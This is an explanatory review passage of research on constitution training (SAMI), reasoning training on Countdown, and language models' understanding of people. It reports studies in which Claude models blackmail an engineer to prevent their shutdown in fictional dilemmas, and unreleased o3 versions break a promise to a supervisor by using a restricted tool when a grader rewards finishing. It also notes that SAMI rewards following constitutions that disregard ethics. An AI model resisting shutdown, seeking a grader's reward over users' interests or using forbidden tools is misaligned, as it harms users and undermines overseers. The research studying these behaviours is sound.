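The contrast over constitutions compares the numbers within each row. Response 1 is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable under constitution 1 as under constitution 2. A reader who first thought the two constitutions equally likely would give constitution 1 a probability of 0.88 after seeing the response, so the contrast is log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.57. For response 2, the corresponding probability is 0.95 and the contrast is 0.64. The average is about 0.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The maximum is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which the model would reach if every response identified its constitution with certainty.

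The contrast over responses compares the numbers within each column and averages about 0.53, so the whole objective is about 0.57. Most of the room for improvement is in the second column, where response 2 is only about 2.7 times as probable as response 1.

This calculation rewards responses that are recognisable as products of their constitutions, whether or not the responses are good. Stating the principle in a response may be an easy way to make it recognisable. When someone asked for pranks with a pen, the trained model replied that "as per the constitution" it could not suggest illegal or unethical ones, and then offered harmless ideas.

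### What SAMI achieved

Fränken and colleagues trained three base models for three iterations each. In the first two experiments, they compared the trained models with the original base model and with Mistral 7B Instruct, a version of the small model Mistral 7B that its developer had trained to follow instructions. For each of 250 queries per comparison, GPT-4 judged which of two responses better followed the constitution. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

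| Model and task | Writer of the principles | Wins against base model | Wins against Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, helpfulness queries | Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, harmlessness queries | Claude 3 Opus | 77% | 57% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Mistral 7B Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 70% | 44% |
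| Mixtral 8x7B, summaries | Claude 3 Opus | 62% | 68% |

SAMI's gains over the base models are clear. Fränken and colleagues also claim that it aligns models better than instruction training, but the evidence for that is much weaker. With 250 queries, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a 54% win rate is barely distinguishable from a tie. On summaries, the small model lost to the instruction-trained model more often than it won. Mixtral, a larger model, was already slightly ahead of Mistral 7B Instruct before any SAMI training.

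The summary experiment also tested whether a weaker model can write principles for a stronger one, which would matter if developers had to guide models more capable than any available supervisor. Principles from Mistral 7B Instruct worked about as well as those from Claude. However, the principles only asked for concise and comprehensive summaries, so a weaker model was unlikely to write them badly.

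In the third experiment, Llama 3 70B learned 15 principles for the style of a summary, such as talking like a pirate or using emojis, along with their opposites. The team held back five more principles for testing. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought), it beat the base model 68% of the time on the learned principles and 67% on the new ones. Without this reasoning, the figures were 60% and 63%, so in both cases the model had learned more than the 15 individual principles. But the new principles, which included being satirical and being analytical, also concerned style, and a new moral principle might be harder to follow.

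If SAMI training goes on too long, the model forgets what it had learned and produces gibberish, so the researchers took only a few training steps per iteration. Dialogue responses also grew longer, and GPT-4, which judged them, tends to favour longer responses. To correct for this, the researchers calculated separate win rates for responses that were longer than the base model's and for those that were not, then averaged the two. SAMI uses no human ratings, but the models that wrote the principles were already trained assistants, and the researchers shortened Claude's dialogue principles by hand.

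A more serious limitation for alignment is that SAMI's objective treats good and bad principles alike. Two of the four dialogue constitutions required the model to answer every request and disregard ethics and law, and SAMI rewarded it for following them too. Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help train models to follow harmful principles, though they expect the ability to follow principles to do more good than harm. Levine and colleagues argue that an assistant should follow its user's preferences only within limits that protect other people. Any such limits would have to come from outside SAMI.

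A small follow-up suggests that a model can follow a constitution better without giving better answers. Govande (2025), in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, used SAMI to train Llama 3.1 8B on tasks from role-play to coding. The base model's own responses gave too weak a signal, so he used responses from its instruction-trained version. When GPT-4 judged adherence to the principles, the SAMI model won 57.5% of comparisons with a model trained by direct preference optimization, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. When GPT-4 chose the better answer without seeing any principles, win rates were between 49% and 51%.

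In a separate test on school mathematics, SAMI raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B by 1.1 percentage points, while ordinary training on step-by-step solutions raised it by 3.2. Govande suspects that SAMI helped less because it gave the principle "think step by step" no more weight than one about formatting.

### How far training on principles carries over

In the SAMI experiments, the constitution was always in the prompt. Developers also want an assistant to follow its principles when they are not in the prompt, and in situations the principles do not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic with other training methods. They measured how often Claude models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their shutdown.

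Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15% after training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

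In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such training also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn reward.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than showing the behaviour alone. Their data support this, but Claude had also rewritten each answer in the advice conversations to fit the constitution as closely as possible. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered a great deal, and its effect is hard to separate from the effect of explaining the answers.

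Kutasov and colleagues also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested that situation by training a small open model from OpenAI on a constitution and then rewarding it for breaking the rules. The constitution training slowed some of the bad learning but did not prevent it, and giving reasons for the rules made little difference. The reasons were peculiar, though. One constitution justified honesty and avoiding harm by their benefits to America. Better reasons might work better, but a developer who relies on a constitution still has to check that later training does not reward breaking it.

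## How models learn to reason better, and whether it helps them understand people (2024–2026)

Since 2024, much of Gandhi's research has been about how language models learn to solve problems, mainly arithmetic puzzles with no people in them. Working out what someone wants also takes reasoning, because an observer has to consider several explanations of what the person did and drop those that don't fit. A model that learned to search this way on puzzles might therefore do better on questions like BigToM's backward-belief ones, but the evidence is mixed.

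### Training on the search as well as the solution

In the number game Countdown, players add, subtract, multiply and divide a set of numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Most people would try a few combinations that fail before finding it. Written solutions usually leave out these failed attempts, so a language model trained on them has few examples of how to recover from a mistake.

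Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether failures are worth including in training data. They trained two small language models from scratch on the same 500,000 Countdown problems, one using only the steps of an optimal solution and the other using complete searches by simple programs. These searches were written out as text, including every dead end and return to an earlier step, and only 57% of them reached the target.

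On new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems and the model trained on optimal solutions solved 25.73%, although the search-trained model had seen far fewer correct solutions. Part of its advantage was that it could make many attempts within a search, which counted as correct if the solution appeared anywhere in it. The other model had to choose the right first step without trying alternatives. Being able to try again after a mistake is also the practical argument for teaching a model to search.

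The team then improved the search model in two ways. The first, called STaR, trained the model on its own successful attempts at many problems. The second was a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches. Each raised accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved models also solved about 36% of a set of problems that the search programs had failed to solve when the team built the training data. However, the programs had tried only one of 12 search strategies on each of these problems, so another strategy might have worked. On problems that none of the 12 could solve, the models succeeded about 4% of the time.

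### Four habits that make practice pay off

Companies now use reinforcement learning on a large scale to improve reasoning, but some models gain much more from it than others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both started poor at Countdown and received identical training. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% correct, compared with about 30% for Llama.

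The researchers looked for four behaviours in what the models wrote, which the puzzle above can illustrate. Backtracking is when a model starts with 30 + 4, gets nowhere and returns to the original numbers. Backward chaining is when it notices that 32 is 8 × 4 and works back from there to what it still needs. Making 8 from 25, 30 and 3 is then a subgoal, an intermediate step towards the target. Verification means checking a result, for example by calculating that 30 − 25 + 3 is 8.

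Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed particular combinations of them, and briefly trained Llama on these solutions before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples included backtracking.

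Longer answers alone did not help. When the examples contained no reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, performance stayed at about 30–35%. Examples with all the behaviours but only wrong answers worked as well as examples with correct ones. Correctness still mattered in the reinforcement learning that followed, which rewarded only correct answers. Llama learned ways of searching from the examples, then learned from the reward which of them worked. When the examples included all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during training, while subgoals and backward chaining declined.

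These examples all came from Countdown, so the team also tried a more general source. The behaviours were rare even in collections of mathematical web pages. The team used one collection to make two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the behaviours and one with hardly any, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both in the same format. After further training on the rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, but it improved little after training on the other set. This is the most convincing of the experiments because the same model rewrote both sets, so the difference is unlikely to come from Qwen's style. However, the final test was again Countdown, and Gandhi and colleagues expect other behaviours to help on other tasks.

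### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or amplify them?

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. They sampled four attempts per problem, so a model that backtracks in one attempt out of 100 would backtrack at least once on about 4% of problems (1 − 0.99⁴), and training would reward the backtracking only when that attempt also succeeded.

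This explains Llama's failure well, but it limits what training can achieve less than it may seem to. Amplifying several familiar steps can produce a combination that the model had never used. The *Stream of Search* results suggest this too, since the models trained by reinforcement came to search less like any of the programs they had imitated and solved a few problems that none of the 12 strategies could. A run of 250 training steps on a 3-billion-parameter model is also weak evidence about what much longer training could produce.

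Gandhi's later work focuses more on the supply of practice problems. *Endless Terminals* (2026) presents a system that generates tasks for AI agents working at a computer's command line, along with tests that check whether the agent succeeded. Training on these tasks improved results on human-written benchmarks, and Gandhi and his co-authors conclude that simple reinforcement learning works if there are enough environments to practise in. The two findings are compatible, because a model needs some useful habits to begin with and then many problems on which to learn when those habits help.

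### People solving the same kind of puzzle

The four behaviours are supposed to resemble those of human experts. To see what ordinary people do, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, including Gandhi, asked 640 participants to say their thoughts aloud while playing the Game of 24, a version of Countdown in which the target is always 24 (*Scaling up the think-aloud method*, 2025). Psychologists have long used such recordings, but analysing them by hand is slow, so the researchers used software to transcribe the speech and a language model to convert each transcript into a graph of the combinations the person had considered.

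Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 usable trials in under two hours for $74. At the pace of the two researchers who coded a sample, the job would have taken 816 hours. Claude agreed with the researchers somewhat less than they agreed with each other. Talking slowed participants down by a few seconds but didn't change which problems were easy or hard.

People set subgoals in only 9% of trials. They solved 65% of the problems on which they set exactly one subgoal, compared with 53% of those on which they set none, although subgoals may come to mind more readily on easier problems. They had the most trouble with division, solving 20% of the problems that required it and 59% of the rest. In 47% of their failures on division problems, they never tried dividing. Llama's difficulty was similar, in that it hardly ever produced the useful step.

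Wurgaft and colleagues compared people only with a program that made random moves. Graphing a language model's attempts in the same way would show whether it explores the same paths as people and gives up on them at the same point. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares people and models more directly, using 1,346 spoken solutions from 236 people and written solutions from 15 models to the same 30 everyday problems.

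All such comparisons depend on how accurately the written words reflect the reasoning. People leave things out when they think aloud, and models may too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) warns that researchers rarely test the validity of written reasoning directly, because no program can check ordinary language. Even in the Countdown study, as Qwen's answers improved, it eventually stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another, so its text showed less about how it was evaluating them.

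### When a kettle costs $10,000

If someone says that a kettle cost $10,000, most listeners conclude that it was expensive and that the price was nowhere near $10,000. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, with Gandhi as a co-author, used a Bayesian model of this inference to find out where language models go wrong. In the model, which Justine Kao and colleagues published in 2014, the listener asks which price *s* and attitude *a* would best explain the speaker's words *u*, given the possible goals *g*:

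P(s, a | u) ∝ Σ P(u | s, a, g) × P(s) × P(a | s) × P(g)

The sum is over goals, such as stating the exact price or expressing annoyance. In a simplified case, suppose one kettle in 10,000 costs $10,000 and the rest cost about $50. Buyers of a $10,000 kettle always state its price, and one in 100 buyers of an ordinary kettle exaggerates by saying "$10,000". The literal explanation then has a weight of 0.0001 and the exaggeration about 0.01, so a buyer who says "$10,000" is about 100 times as likely to have bought an ordinary kettle as a $10,000 one.

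GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly took such statements too literally, even though their own estimates contained the information needed to interpret them. Their estimates of what kettles, watches and laptops normally cost correlated with people's at 0.89 or higher. When the researchers put each model's estimates of prices and attitudes into the Bayesian formula, the results correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9, helped by the fact that two of the formula's parameters had been tuned to human data.

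The researchers therefore put a worked example in the prompt, in which someone reasons about a toaster that supposedly cost $1,000. They tried several versions:

| Correlation with people's interpretations | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Example about prices and the speaker's goals | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
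| Example about prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Formula, with all estimates from the language model | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Reasoning helped, as it did in the emotion study, where models agreed with people more often if they wrote out their reasoning first. But the most useful example was a reminder of what toasters normally cost, and it didn't mention the speaker's goal. The two shorter examples ended with the same answer, so the difference in how much they helped probably comes from the reasoning. The combined example answered a different question, whether the speaker found the toaster expensive, which may be why it helped less than the price reminder. On this evidence, the Bayesian model was very good for locating the failure, but the fix depended less on reasoning about other minds than the theory would suggest.

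Some newer models make a similar mistake. *CogGym* (2026) repeats one item from the study, in which Fred says his new laptop cost $51. People put the probability that it really cost $51 at only about 19%. GPT-5.2 put it at about 80% and Gemini at 100%, while Claude Opus switched between near-certainty and rating every price equally likely. This is a single odd item, and GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, but getting better at mathematics had evidently not fixed the problem.

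### Reasoning models on theory-of-mind tests

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against a general benefit. It used three theory-of-mind benchmarks to compare models trained to reason at length with similar models that answer directly. In its results, the reasoning model did better in 7 of 15 comparisons. It did better in all five on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, and worse in all five on ToMATO, which uses conversations. It did better in two of five on HiToM, whose hardest questions involve four levels of nested belief (what one character thinks another thinks, and so on).

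Gong and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that reasoning for too long can lead models to wrong answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode rose from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. The second is that models compare the answer options and pick the most plausible one without first working out what each character believes. Some models improved markedly on HiToM when the researchers removed the options.

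The evidence for the first explanation may partly be a side effect of the experiment's length limit. Where they could, the researchers limited answers to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where the limit would cut an answer off. Some of these errors may therefore be unfinished answers. In that case, stopping the model early would help by making it answer before it reached the limit. This objection applies less easily to the losses on ToMATO, where long answers played a smaller part.

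De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models were less affected by small changes to a story. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' results, since a model can be more consistent without being more accurate on average. Gong and colleagues showed that gains in mathematics and coding did not automatically carry over to understanding people. All the models they tested date from 2024 or 2025, so later ones may do better.

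### What can be rewarded

Training is a likely reason for the difference. In Countdown, a program can check whether the expression equals 32, but it can't check what a person meant or wanted, so developers have to rely on a grader, such as a human rater or another model, whose judgement only approximates the person's intention. A model can then earn rewards either by serving the person or by working out what the grader will score highly, and its behaviour looks the same as long as the grader's judgement matches the person's intention.

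In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its users prefer. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and research papers. For one copy, the documents claimed that the grader rewards one style of computer code and users prefer another. For the other copy, they claimed the reverse. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the researchers call the model reward-seeking. The documents set the two preferences against each other because a model told only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing.

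The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and later versions increasingly sided with the grader. In a test of honesty, a model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish its task without the tool. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

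The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main change is the fall to 9% when it expected honesty to be rewarded. That gives users little protection when the grader doesn't reward serving their interests. These were unreleased versions without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than on others. The results still show that reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to the grader as well as better at solving problems. Working out what a grader will reward is a kind of theory of mind, and a model could become very good at it without giving more weight to what the user wants.

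Predicting actions that a computer can record partly avoids the problem. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), another of Gandhi's papers, a model predicts a computer user's next actions, and its predictions are scored against what the user did. One user kept switching between a cricket match and a dashboard for monitoring AI training. A prediction that the user would return to the open dashboard scored 0.72, while one that the user would open it in a new tab and later click on a recommended video scored 0.52. The record shows which tab the user chose, but not whether they were bored with the work or just waiting for it to finish, which a helpful assistant might need to know.
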